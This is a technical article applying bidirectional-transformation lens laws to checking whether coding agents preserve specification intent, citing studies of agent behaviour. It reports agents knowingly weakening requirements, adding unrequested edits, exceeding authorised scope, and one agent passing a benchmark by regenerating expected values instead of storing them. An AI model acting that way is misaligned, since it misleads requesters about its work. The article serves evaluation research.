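# Checking that AI agents preserve a specification's intent from request to plan to code

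## What can be lost between a request and working code

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that plans a software change, edits files, runs commands and tests the result with little human help. Many developers type a request into a chat window and work with whatever comes back, which is called vibe coding. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) points out that once the chat ends, colleagues have nothing to review and later agents have nothing to read. The usual remedy is spec-driven development, in which someone writes a specification, then a plan and a list of tasks, before the agent writes any code. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), developers then decide what gets built mainly in the specification.

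Each step from request to plan to code can drop or add something. Computer scientists have spent decades on a closely related problem, which is how to keep two descriptions of the same thing consistent when someone edits one of them. Programs that do this are called bidirectional transformations, and lenses are the best-known kind. A sound pair of translations between the two descriptions must satisfy equations called algebraic laws. Whether these laws can also be used to detect a lost requirement depends on what was lost and at which step.

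The requester's intent is what the person asking wants the software to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The written specification states what the code should do, in prose or in a formal language. A translation step is one conversion between the request and the code, such as from specification to plan or from plan to code. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) uses "intent gap" for the part of a team's intent that is never written down. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for the difference between what a user means and what the program does, across every translation step.

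### One request, followed to the code

Lahiri gives the example of a one-line request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A typical language model generates a line of Python that returns [1,2,3,4]. Both readings give the same result for any list without repeats, so a test that uses only such lists cannot distinguish them.

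A postcondition will. This is a condition that the output must meet whatever the input was. Lahiri writes one for the second reading, in two parts:

- for every x in the result, x occurs exactly once in the input;
- for every x that occurs exactly once in the input, x is in the result.

The list [1,2,3,4] violates the first part of the postcondition, because 2 occurs twice in the input. The list [1,3,4] meets both parts, but so do [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4]. The postcondition resolves the one ambiguity it was written for, but it doesn't specify the order of the output or how many copies of each element the output may contain.

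Now suppose the requester wants [1,3,4], with the numbers in their original order, and asks the agent to "remove duplicates, keep the order". The agent writes a specification to return one copy of each number, in the original order. It has misread "remove duplicates", which is ambiguous, and the mistake carries through to every later step. The agent then plans to convert the list to a set and back. Python's sets do not keep order, so the plan drops a requirement from the specification. While writing the code, the agent adds behaviour nobody asked for by skipping any entry that is not an integer, where the requester would have expected an error.

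The result might be a single line:

`return list({x for x in numbers if isinstance(x, int)})`

In the standard version of Python, this line happens to return [1,2,3,4], in order, for Lahiri's list, so a test on that list would miss the dropped requirement. But given [3,1,2], it returns [1,2,3].

### What agents drop, add and misread

Agents sometimes drop requirements knowingly. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied cases where an agent considers a design that meets a requirement and then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. One task was to add a method to cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. When some input fields failed to convert, the method had to repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. The agent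 first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. That design would have lost the original error for any failed field the new data did not cover, so the agent instead merged all the old input with the new, which can overwrite a field that had already converted. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and its code failed two of 69 tests.

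Wang and Zhang sort agents' reasons for departing from a requirement into four types. An agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some of the cases it covers will never arise, settle for a weaker version, or give it up in favour of another requirement that seems to conflict with it. When asked before writing any code, agents reported at least one such choice in 61 of 113 tasks when running on GPT-5.6 Luna and in 105 when running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some of these reports concerned choices the agent had not yet settled, and the counts do not measure defects in finished code. Self-review helped little in the same experiments. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent passed 43.4% of tasks unaided and 44.2% when told to check its plan for mistakes. An agent that has accepted a reason for dropping a requirement tends to accept it again on review. The pass rate reached 49.6% when the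 researchers first asked the agent, as an adviser to the task's maintainers, where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and then had it recheck each answer against the task description.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measures added behaviour directly. The researchers took 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes) from 18 models, split each into blocks of changed lines, removed the blocks one at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, 11% of the blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks that they probed, 89% changed what the program did, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on nearby inputs. Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging, and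 agents wrote 83% of it while constructing the fix itself.

The 11% is an upper bound on true excess, because tests miss behaviour that people want. By the same measure, 13.6% of the code in human developers' patches was unneeded. Under a stricter check, which also compares behaviour with the developer's patch, the ranking reverses and agents do 4.5 percentage points worse than developers.

Written limits on what a coding agent may do seem to matter a good deal. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 paired scenarios. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a list of what it was and was not authorised to do, but it did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that list.

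Gaps in a request cause more trouble for agents than they did for human developers. Tacheny and colleagues observe that a developer given a ticket with little detail remembered earlier discussions and could ask questions. An agent guesses and returns something that looks complete. Adding more text does not necessarily help. In their account, one person's agent expands a three-line need into forty pages, the next person's agent reduces it to five bullets, and no one reads the full text.

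*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a coding agent to ask the client questions before starting work. Its 100 tasks are based on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, can question a simulated client who holds the full requirements, and then builds the software alone. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every acceptance test in 6% of tasks without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The best model in the comparison, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking.

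Some of the remaining failures arise later in the chain. In a separate run, Li and colleagues quizzed each model on 512 requirements. For between 6.1% and 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the model explained the requirement correctly but its code failed the tests for it.

The hardest losses to notice involve constraints, the rules about what an agent may touch while pursuing its goal. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 tasks, each in a fully specified version and six versions where the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing, for 20,160 runs in total. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that fall follows from the design, since no agent can be expected to obey a rule it has never seen. Still, a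 requester who checked only whether tasks were completed would have noticed almost no difference.

### Checking the code and checking the specification

Verification checks the code against the written specification, and validation checks the specification against the requester's intent. Engineers summarize the two as building the product right and building the right product. Edsger Dijkstra made the same distinction in 1989, in a passage reproduced in *Engineering and Software Engineering*. He called a formal specification a "logical 'firewall'" between the correctness problem (how to design something that meets the specification) and the "pleasantness problem" (whether something that meets it is what we would like to have).

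On the verification side there is a range of instruments:

- A test pairs one input with the expected output, for example [1,2,3,2,4] with [1,3,4]. Passing it proves nothing about other inputs.
- A contract is a condition written into the code, like Lahiri's postcondition, which the program checks each time it runs. A property-based test tries such a condition on thousands of random inputs.
- A formal specification states the conditions in a language with a precise mathematical meaning, such as Dafny or Verus. Translating prose into such a language is called formalization.
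- A verifier is a program that checks by proof whether the code meets a formal specification, for every possible input.

Moving along this range strengthens the check on the code but doesn't bring the specification closer to what the requester meant. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* gives an example of a property for a sorting function, that no element of the result is larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list also has this property. The essay also notes that a full formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program.

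No machine can take over the validation because, as Lahiri writes, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is anything that can supply the right answer to compare against. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) defines the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs, and a program is correct if and only if it belongs to that set. A checker has the prompt and the formal specification, but not the set. If the prompt had mentioned everything the user wanted, the specification would probably include it, so anything missing from the specification is most likely missing from the prompt too, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

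*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns a stored value when given its key. The agent achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had thought to write down that a store must store what its clients give it, so a proof that the code met the written requirements would not have closed the gap. Krentsel and colleagues trace such gaps to omission, ambiguity, conflict between requirements, and change in what people want.

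A model trained on past judgments could replace the requester, but it could match every recorded judgment and still go wrong on the next case. A requirement can be complete if, for example, all that anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is that it output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs. Most software is not like that, so *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) relies on human approval to check that the specification matches the intent. There are automatic measures of specification quality, and a tool called TiCoder asks users to accept or reject sample tests, but both depend on people giving correct examples or answers.

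### An older version of the problem

Lenses come from databases. A database view is a summary computed from fuller tables, and the view-update problem is how to change the tables when someone edits the summary. For example, a table might hold employees' names, departments and salaries, and a view might list the names of everyone in Sales. If a manager deletes Kim from the view, the database could delete Kim's record or move Kim to another department. Both changes produce the edited view, but they affect Kim very differently. *Making View Update Strategies Programmable* (2018) describes this choice between deleting a record and changing a value in it, and concludes that it is difficult to pick a suitable strategy automatically. Adding a name to the view raises a similar difficulty, because the view contains no salary to put in the table.

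*The View Update Problem Revisited* (2012) credits the general formulation of the problem to François Bancilhon and Nicolas Spyratos, who treated views and updates as arbitrary mathematical functions. In *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, Foster, Greenwald and colleagues made it a problem of language design. Every program in their language runs in two directions. The forward direction reduces detailed data to a simplified view. The backward direction produces updated data from an edited view and the original data, which it needs because the view leaves so much out. The lens laws constrain the two directions together. Roughly, they forbid the backward direction to lose an edit or to change anything when there was no edit.

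Code and specification roughly fit this pattern, with the code as the detailed source and the specification as the view. One function, get, derives a specification from the code, and another, put, updates the existing code to match a changed specification. The fit is loosest for get, because a database computes its view with an exact query, whereas deriving a prose specification from a program requires judgment from a person or a language model.

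In the list function from earlier, the code omits the specification's requirement to keep the order. It also adds a filter that skips entries, which nothing in the specification calls for. The specification and the code share the same wrong reading of "duplicates". Which of these losses can an algebraic law detect?

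## The lens laws applied to a specification and its code

Foster and colleagues write c for the source, here the code, and a for the view, here the written specification. get(c) is the specification that get extracts from the code, and put(a, c) is the updated code that put produces from specification a and the existing code c. Together the two functions form a lens.

Their first example is an address book. The source gives a phone number and a web address for each person, and the view gives only the phone numbers. Someone edits the view by changing Pat's number, deleting Chris and adding Jo. The put function then updates the source. It changes Pat's number but keeps Pat's web address, deletes everything about Chris, and adds Jo with a default web address, because neither the edited view nor the old source contains one. An agent that updates a project from an edited specification does the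 same kind of work.

Three laws relate the two functions:

- GetPut: put(get(c), c) = c. Putting an unchanged specification back leaves the code unchanged.
- PutGet: get(put(a, c)) = a. After a specification goes into the code, get returns exactly that specification.
- PutPut: put(a′, put(a, c)) = put(a′, c). Two puts in a row have the same effect as the second alone.

A lens is well-behaved if it satisfies GetPut and PutGet, and very well-behaved if it also satisfies PutPut. Foster and colleagues give a small counterexample for each law, and each counterexample corresponds to a recognisable fault in an agent's work.

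### GetPut and unrequested edits

The counterexample to GetPut has a name and a number as its source and the name alone as its view. The put function writes the name and resets the number to 0, so reading the name from ("Pat", 1) and putting it straight back gives ("Pat", 0). PutGet still holds, because a get after a put always returns the name that was put. An agent makes the same mistake if its code already meets the specification and the agent changes something else anyway.

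In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a GetPut test. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each, and then gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone, although the researchers allowed changes to tests, comments and documentation. Across five models, the agents changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

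The instructions greatly affected how often GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone. It did so in 60.5% of cases when it received only the bug report, and in 36.5% when the prompt told it to edit the codebase. When the prompt told it to reproduce the bug but didn't mention that it could then leave the code unchanged, the figure was 47.5%. When the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and to make no change if the bug was gone, the figure was 88.5%. More reasoning effort had no significant effect.

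The prompt that worked best on fixed code made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to leave real bugs unfixed. In 150 further tasks, a faulty earlier patch had left the bug in place, so the agent needed to change the code. The model wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of these tasks with the plain bug report and in 93.6% with the better prompt. The lens laws would lead us to expect this, because a put that always returns the old code satisfies GetPut but violates PutGet every time the specification changes. A team that tests only for unrequested edits will therefore reward agents for leaving code alone even when it needs to change.

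GetPut also applies only when the specification has not changed, but most unrequested edits accompany a requested one. All the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues counted were in patches that completed a real task, so a GetPut test would have found none of them.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, studied such edits under tighter control by inserting one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. In one function that needed a change to a single line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation and resampling that no test required. Zhu and colleagues measured how much of each function a model changed beyond the smallest repair, with 0 meaning no excess. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131.

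### PutGet and dropped requirements

In the counterexample for PutGet, the view contains more information than the source can hold. The source is a name, and the view is a name with a number. The get function always supplies 0 as the number, and put keeps the name and discards the number. If someone changes the number to 1 and puts the view back, the next get returns 0. GetPut still holds, because putting back an unchanged view leaves the source unchanged.

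The function that removes duplicates from a list failed in this way because it did not keep the original order, as the specification required. A get that examined the order of the output would return a specification without that requirement, and comparing it with the original specification would show that the requirement was missing.

That function had no earlier version for put to update. Foster, Matsuda and Voigtländer note in *Three Complementary Approaches to Bidirectional Programming* that lens definitions often include a third function for this case, create(a), with the law get(create(a)) = a. GetPut does not apply to a first version, because there is no existing code to preserve. The create law catches the filter that the agent added to skip non-integers if get lists everything the code does, because the filter then appears in get's output but not in a. If get reports only on order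 and duplicates, the check misses it.

PutGet implies a test that doesn't require get. Suppose put(a, c) and put(a′, c) are the same code. Applying get to both gives a = a′, so different specifications must produce different code when put starts from the same c. An agent that writes identical code for a limit of 100 and a limit of 200 has therefore dropped the limit, whatever get is. Foster and colleagues used this test many times while designing their language, to reject faulty lenses quickly. Passing the test doesn't prove that PutGet holds, since the two programs may differ only in a comment and both ignore the limit.

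Foster and colleagues also prove a result that applies to teams who throw the old code away and regenerate it from the specification, which means their put ignores its second argument. If such a lens is well-behaved and put accepts every specification, then each specification must correspond to exactly one program. By GetPut, put must rebuild the old code c exactly, here from the specification alone, so no two programs can share a specification. Almost every real specification leaves something open, so regenerating the code from it will change details that nobody asked to change.

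### PutPut and the order of past edits

The standard example of a lens that breaks only PutPut has a version counter. The source is a text with a version number, and the view is the text. The put function writes the new text and adds 1 to the number if the new text differs from the old. GetPut and PutGet hold, but PutPut fails because two successive changes add 2 to the number, while changing directly to the final text adds 1.

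Nobody would call that counter a defect, and many projects keep changelogs that behave the same way. Johnson and Rosebrugh acknowledge in *Lens put-put laws* (2012) that many authors have argued "for good reasons" that PutPut is too strong in a range of applications. Foster and colleagues made the law optional because several operations they needed for trees violate it. When code violates PutPut, someone therefore has to look at it and judge whether the dependence on history is intended.

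Sometimes it plainly is not. Take a service that limits how many requests it accepts per minute. Its code has two settings: the limit, which is 100, and the place where it stores its count of requests, which is Redis, a database server that several copies of the service can share. The specification states only the limit, so

get(limit, storage) = limit.

The correct put changes the limit and nothing else:

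put(a, (limit, storage)) = (a, storage).

Now suppose an agent implements a second put. If the specification and the code have the same limit, this put returns the code unchanged. Otherwise it writes the new limit and also switches the storage to memory, so each copy of the service keeps its own count. Three running copies could then together accept three times the stated limit.

The second put satisfies GetPut, because putting 100 into (100, Redis) returns (100, Redis). It satisfies PutGet too. Putting 200 into (100, Redis) gives (200, memory), from which get returns 200. The fault appears when someone changes the limit to 200 and then restores it:

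put(100, put(200, (100, Redis))) = put(100, (200, memory)) = (100, memory).

PutPut requires this to equal put(100, (100, Redis)), which is (100, Redis). With the correct put, both sides are (100, Redis).

The values chosen for the test matter here. If the limit goes from 100 to 200 and then to 300, the second put produces (300, memory). It produces the same result going directly from 100 to 300, so the law appears to hold. Only a return to the original value exposes the switch. Foster, Matsuda and Voigtländer point out that PutPut and GetPut together imply exactly this kind of test, in which an edit followed by its reversal restores the source:

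put(get(c), put(a, c)) = c.

For an agent, this means changing the specification and letting the agent update the code, then changing the specification back, letting the agent update the code again, and comparing the result with the original code. The test would also detect the 60 lines that GPT-5.4 added, unless the agent happened to remove them during the second update. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) applies the same method to documents.

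A simpler test is to give an agent the same specification twice in a row and check that it makes no changes the second time. An agent that obeys GetPut and PutGet should pass. *Theory Lens_Laws*, a set of machine-checked proofs for the Isabelle proof assistant, includes the lemma that put(put(c, a), a) = put(c, a), where c is the source and a is the view. By PutGet, get returns a after the first put. The second put therefore puts back an unchanged view, which by GetPut changes nothing. The put that switches storage passes this test, since it leaves the code alone once the limit matches.

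Even together, the three laws do not rule out every unrequested edit. For example, a put could swap Redis and memory whenever the limit changes between even and odd. Restoring the limit always restores the storage, so this put is very well-behaved, and the laws alone give no reason to prefer the correct put.

For some choices of get, no put can satisfy all three laws. Foster, Matsuda and Voigtländer consider a get that returns the first half of a list, rounding down, so that the view of [x, y, z] is [x]. If someone deletes x from the view, PutGet requires the new source to have an empty first half, so it has at most one element. If they then put x back, the laws require put to return the original [x, y, z], but a list with at most one element cannot hold both y and z. An agent has the same problem when someone deletes a feature from the specification and then restores it. If the agent deleted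 the feature's code, the restored specification does not contain enough detail to recover that exact code.

*SpecPath* (2026) tests agents for a weaker kind of independence from history than PutPut. It checks whether the final code is correct in each case, whereas PutPut requires the final code to be the same. In real projects, later comments on an issue may replace a rule, narrow it or withdraw a workaround. The benchmark presents the same final requirements either directly or through one of four histories of such revisions, while the repository and the checks stay the same. Agents met the final requirements in 78.8% of cases when they saw them directly and in 78.7% on average across the histories. Despite the near-identical averages, there were many tasks that an agent solved from the direct statement but failed after some history.

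### Refusing a change

A lens is total when get returns a result for every source in use and put returns a result for every possible view with every source. Without this condition, the first two laws are easy to satisfy. Foster and colleagues observe that any get forms a well-behaved lens with a put that returns a result only when the view is unchanged. Similarly, an agent that refused every change to the specification would never break either law.

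An agent is right to refuse some changes, such as a limit of minus five or two requirements that contradict each other, because no code can implement them. Foster, Matsuda and Voigtländer allow for refusals by using weakened forms of PutGet and PutPut, which apply only when put returns a result. For the half-list example, they define a put that rejects any view whose length differs from the old one, and this put satisfies GetPut and both weakened laws. They add that the aim must be to make put work on as many inputs as possible. Anyone who checks an agent against the laws should likewise count how many changes it declined, because an agent can get a high pass rate by accepting only the easy ones.

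### From specification to plan to code

An agent usually translates in more than one step. Let the first lens link the code to a plan, with functions get₁ and put₁, and let the second link the plan to the specification, with get₂ and put₂. Foster and colleagues combine two such lenses into one. To read a specification off the code, apply get₁ and then get₂. In the other direction,

put(a, c) = put₁(put₂(a, get₁(c)), c).

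Reading from the inside outwards, get₁ extracts the current plan from the code, put₂ writes the new specification into that plan, and put₁ writes the changed plan into the code. Suppose the service's code has a third setting, for the format of its logs, which is JSON. The plan covers the limit and the storage, and the specification covers the limit. Someone changes the limit to 200:

1. get₁(100, Redis, JSON) = (100, Redis).
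2. put₂(200, (100, Redis)) = (200, Redis).
3. put₁((200, Redis), (100, Redis, JSON)) = (200, Redis, JSON).

Each put restores the detail that its own view leaves out.

If both lenses are well-behaved, so is the combination. For GetPut, start with unchanged code c and its specification. The second lens satisfies GetPut, so put₂ returns the current plan, get₁(c). The first lens does too, so putting that plan back returns c. For PutGet, let p be the new plan that put₂ produces from the specification a. Then get₁ applied to the new code returns p by PutGet for the first lens, and get₂(p) returns a by PutGet for the second. A similar argument covers PutPut, and the same reasoning extends to chains of any length. The main practical benefit of the laws is that a team can check each translation step separately and still draw a conclusion about the whole chain.

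The proof requires the two lenses to agree on what counts as a plan. put₂ must accept every plan that get₁ can extract, and put₁ must correctly handle every plan that put₂ can produce. If the planning step adds a line about how long a refused client must wait, but the coding step recognises only limits and storage, the waiting time is lost between the two. This can happen even if the planning step is lawful for plans with waiting times and the coding step is lawful for plans without them.

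The formula also takes the plan from the current code, whereas many agents read a plan stored in a separate document. If a developer later moves the storage from Redis to another database by hand, the stored plan still specifies Redis, and an agent that works from it will undo the developer's change. The formula avoids this because get₁(c) already reflects the change. However, reading a plan off existing code is harder than opening a file, and the proof assumes it can be done reliably.

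### What a language model would have to satisfy

The equations assume that put and get are fixed functions, that get has a definite result for any code, and that there is a way to tell whether two programs or two specifications are equal. All three assumptions hold for a script that edits one number in a settings file, but each is hard to satisfy with a language model.

Models do not return the same output each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Some used temperature 0, which makes the model always choose its most probable next token and should in theory remove all randomness. Yet across ten runs at this setting, one agent using the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. According to *The Token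 Not Taken* (2026), one reason is that providers process a prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the make-up of the batch, which the requester cannot control, can slightly change the arithmetic inside the model.

Lens theory can accommodate a put with several possible results. In *Reflections on monadic lenses*, Abou-Saleh, Cheney and colleagues (2016) allow put to have side effects, including a choice between results, while get remains an ordinary function. GetPut then requires that putting back an unchanged view always returns the old source, and PutGet requires that every possible result of put has the right view. They prove that lenses with these properties still combine into lawful chains. An agent may therefore write different code on different runs and still be lawful, but the code must satisfy the specification every time. Repeated runs can estimate how often an agent meets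 that standard but cannot prove that it always does.

The same repair does not work for get. Suppose get sometimes returns specification a for code c and sometimes returns b. GetPut requires that putting either specification back into c leaves c unchanged. But get may then return b after a was put, which violates PutGet. So a model that gives different accounts of the same code cannot serve as the get of a well-behaved lens, unless the accounts differ only in wording.

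Whether get has a definite result depends on what the specification contains. A short program can read a numerical limit from a settings file exactly, but the purpose of a change is harder to determine. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes working out the intention behind a code change as "inherently problematic". The first version of Meta's tool to attempt this gave a language model the change's title and summary along with the code. That is sensible engineering, but the result no longer depends on the code alone, so the same code with a different summary could yield a different specification.

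Equality is the most awkward of the three assumptions. Comparing text is too strict. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 produced between six and eleven different programs per experiment, all correct but differing in details such as variable names and comments. A textual check of GetPut or PutPut would report a violation nearly every time.

Comparing test results is too lenient a way to judge whether two versions of a program are equivalent. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an example from a program that reads schedules. An agent and the project's developers had each made the same earlier change, and both versions passed the tests for that change and the one after it. Only the developers' version defined a module-wide alias that later project code relied on. When the agent then had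 to add support for a new way of writing weekday ranges, it succeeded on the developers' version. On its own version, 8 of 10 tests failed because of undefined names in code unrelated to the task.

How equality is defined also affects how often agents appear to break a law. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) repeated the experiment with already-fixed bugs on four models and found that they edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs, compared with the 35% to 65% that Gloaguen and colleagues reported. The studies used different models and tasks, but Mehta also counted any non-empty patch, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to tests, comments and documentation.

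### A lawful translation of the wrong limit

Suppose the earlier service has a limit of 100 and the put is the correct one, which changes only the limit. The written specification is "accept at most 100 requests per minute". The requester meant 100 for each user, but the code counts all requests together, and get reads the number 100 from the code.

All three laws hold. Putting 100 back changes nothing, setting the limit to 200 and then reading it gives 200, and changing the limit twice has the same effect as making only the second change. But if two users each send 60 requests in the same minute, the service refuses 20 that the requester wanted it to accept.

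No law that uses only the specification, the code, get and put could find this error. Suppose a second requester writes the same sentence and does mean a limit on the total. Those four things are the same for both requesters, so any such law must give the same result for both, even though the code is right only for the second. The laws miss the wrong reading of "duplicates" in the list function for the same reason.

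Suppose instead that the specification includes "per user", but the agent writes code that counts all requests together. Checking PutGet can reveal the error if get returns whom the limit applies to as well as the number. The laws are easier to satisfy when get returns less information. In the extreme case, which Foster and colleagues call the constant lens, get returns the same view for every source, put always returns the old source, and every law holds.

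When one model performs both translations, it may also misunderstand "per user" while writing the code and then misunderstand the code in the matching way while describing it, so that the two errors cancel out. Mehta's results suggest that such misunderstandings often recur from run to run. GPT-5 attempted 50 tasks five times each, and on 19 of them it submitted a patch every time without ever passing the tests. The failed patches for a given task resembled one another far more than patches for different tasks did. Using a different model for get should help only partly, because 8 of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run, and the tasks on which GPT-5 and Llama 4 always submitted failing patches overlapped heavily.

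PutGet can also fail when nothing is wrong. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)* (Matsuda, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) considers a `get` function that copies the source into two places, so the source 5 has the view (5, 5). If a user changes the view to (7, 5), they may want the value to become 7 but not have updated the second copy. The right source is then 7, whose view is (7, 7), so PutGet fails even though the user got what they wanted. Or the user may want exactly (7, 5), which no source can produce. The same ambiguity arises when a specification mentions the limit in both an introduction and a table, and someone updates only one of them.

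Matsuda and colleagues conclude that ordinary lenses cannot express what an edit is supposed to achieve. They propose letting a view leave some parts unspecified. The first intention becomes (7, unspecified), and their version of PutGet requires only that the specified part be preserved. This records what the user meant by an edit in a form that the laws can protect, but someone must first know which of the two intentions the user had.

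The same holds for the limit. If the specification becomes the pair (100, per user) and get reads both parts, PutGet protects "per user" as well as the number. Only the requester can supply "per user", and they may not realise it is missing. Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that looks for such gaps. It generates several candidate programs from the same request, finds inputs on which they behave differently, and has the user choose the right result. For this service, a suitable question would be whether all the requests should get through when two users each send 60 in the same minute.

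## Why a changed specification does not determine the change to the code

Suppose the service with the rate limit now accepts 100 requests per minute from all free users combined and 900 from all paying users combined. The specification states only the free limit, and the requester changes it to 200. An agent could leave the paid limit at 900, which suits a requester who has promised paying customers that capacity. Or it could lower the paid limit to 800, which suits a requester whose servers can handle only 1,000 requests per minute in total.

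Write the code's settings as (free, paid), let both be any integers, and let get(free, paid) = free. The put that keeps the paid limit is

put(a, (free, paid)) = (a, paid),

and the put that keeps the total is

put(a, (free, paid)) = (a, free + paid − a).

For the request "free = 200", the put that keeps the paid limit returns (200, 900), and the put that keeps the total returns (200, 800). The first clearly satisfies all three lens laws, and the second does too. It satisfies GetPut because putting back the old free limit returns the old pair. It satisfies PutGet because the new pair always starts with a, the requested free limit. It satisfies PutPut because the sum never changes, so a second put with a′ gives (a′, free + paid − a′), as if the first put had not happened.

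There are infinitely many other candidates. For any integer k, the laws also hold for

put(a, (free, paid)) = (a, paid + k × (free − a)).

Setting k to 0 keeps the paid limit unchanged, and setting it to 1 keeps the total unchanged. Setting it to −9 gives (200, 1800), which suits a requester who wants the paid limit to stay nine times the free one. Testing the laws cannot show which result the requester wants, because all of these puts pass every such test.

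### What a lawful put holds constant

Bancilhon and Spyratos (1981) proved in *Update Semantics of Relational Views* that any lawful way of translating edits amounts to holding something constant. They treat an edit as a function that maps any state of the view to a new state, such as "lower every cost by 10%". A translation of that edit is a change to the source that produces exactly the edited view and leaves the source unchanged whenever the edit leaves the view unchanged. These two conditions correspond to PutGet and GetPut.

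A translator assigns a translation to every edit in some set. It must give the same result whether the user makes two edits one after the other or combines them into one, which is the counterpart of PutPut. Bancilhon and Spyratos also require the set to be complete, meaning that it contains the combination of any two of its edits and that after any edit the user can make another that returns the view to its previous state.

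A complement is a second view that, together with the first, determines the source. If rest(c) is the complement's value for source c, then two different programs with the same specification must have different values of rest. In the example, the paid limit is a complement of the free limit, and so is the total.

The theorem says that a complete set of edits has a translator if and only if some complement can stay constant under every edit in the set. Given such a complement, here the total, the translation works as follows:

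1. Read the specification and the complement off the old code, which gives (100, 1000).
2. Change the specification and keep the complement, which gives (200, 1000).
3. Find the code that has this specification and this complement, which is (200, 800).

At most one program can fit in the last step, because the two views together determine the source. If no program fits, the edit has no translation under that complement.

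To prove the converse, Bancilhon and Spyratos start from a translator and put two sources in the same group if some translated edit leads from one to the other. A translated edit therefore never moves a source to a different group. The group is also a complement, because two sources in the same group with the same view must be identical. The edit leading from one to the other leaves the view unchanged, so it must leave the source unchanged too.

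For lenses the proof is shorter. Take a lens that is total and very well-behaved. Pick any fixed specification a₀ and define

rest(c) = put(a₀, c).

This is a complement, because the specification and rest(c) are enough to rebuild c:

put(get(c), rest(c)) = put(get(c), put(a₀, c)) = put(get(c), c) = c.

The second step uses PutPut and the third uses GetPut. PutPut also shows that rest stays constant when a new specification a goes into the code:

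rest(put(a, c)) = put(a₀, put(a, c)) = put(a₀, c) = rest(c).

The proof also shows how to find out what an agent holds constant, provided that the agent obeys the laws. Let a₀ be a free limit of 0. The pair (100, 900) becomes (0, 900) under the put that keeps the paid limit and (0, 1000) under the put that keeps the total. In each case the second number is the quantity that the put preserves.

A put can preserve something that no requester would ask it to preserve. The earlier put that swaps Redis and memory whenever the limit changes between even and odd is very well-behaved, so it too has a constant complement, which is the storage the service would use if its limit were even.

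### When no lawful put exists

Foster and colleagues point out that if get and put are both total, the three laws require the source to consist of two independent parts, the view and everything else. Every specification must then have the same number of programs, with each program for one specification matched to exactly one program for any other.

Many small programs do not split this way. Suppose a service has logging either off or on in one of two formats, JSON or plain text, and the specification states only whether logging is on. One program fits "off" and two fit "on", so no total put can satisfy all three laws. As with the half-list earlier, the code has nowhere to store the lost detail, here the log format. If the code kept the format setting while logging was off, two programs would fit each specification, and a total put could satisfy all three laws. Dropping PutPut also solves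 the problem, since a put that always turns logging back on in JSON is well-behaved.

An edit can also be impossible under one complement and possible under another. If limits cannot be negative, an edit that sets the free limit to 1,200 has no translation that keeps the total at 1,000, but it has one that keeps the paid limit at 900. An agent that refuses the edit and an agent that makes it may each be following a lawful policy.

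Bancilhon and Spyratos give another example using a small database. One table lists each employee's department, and another lists each department's manager. The view shows employees with their managers but not their departments. Suppose Ann works in Sales under Mia, and no manager runs two departments.

Someone now edits the view to replace Ann with a new employee, Fay. Fay joins Sales if the table of managers is held constant, but the edit has no translation if the table of employees is held constant, because that table still lists Ann.

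### Why there is no default choice

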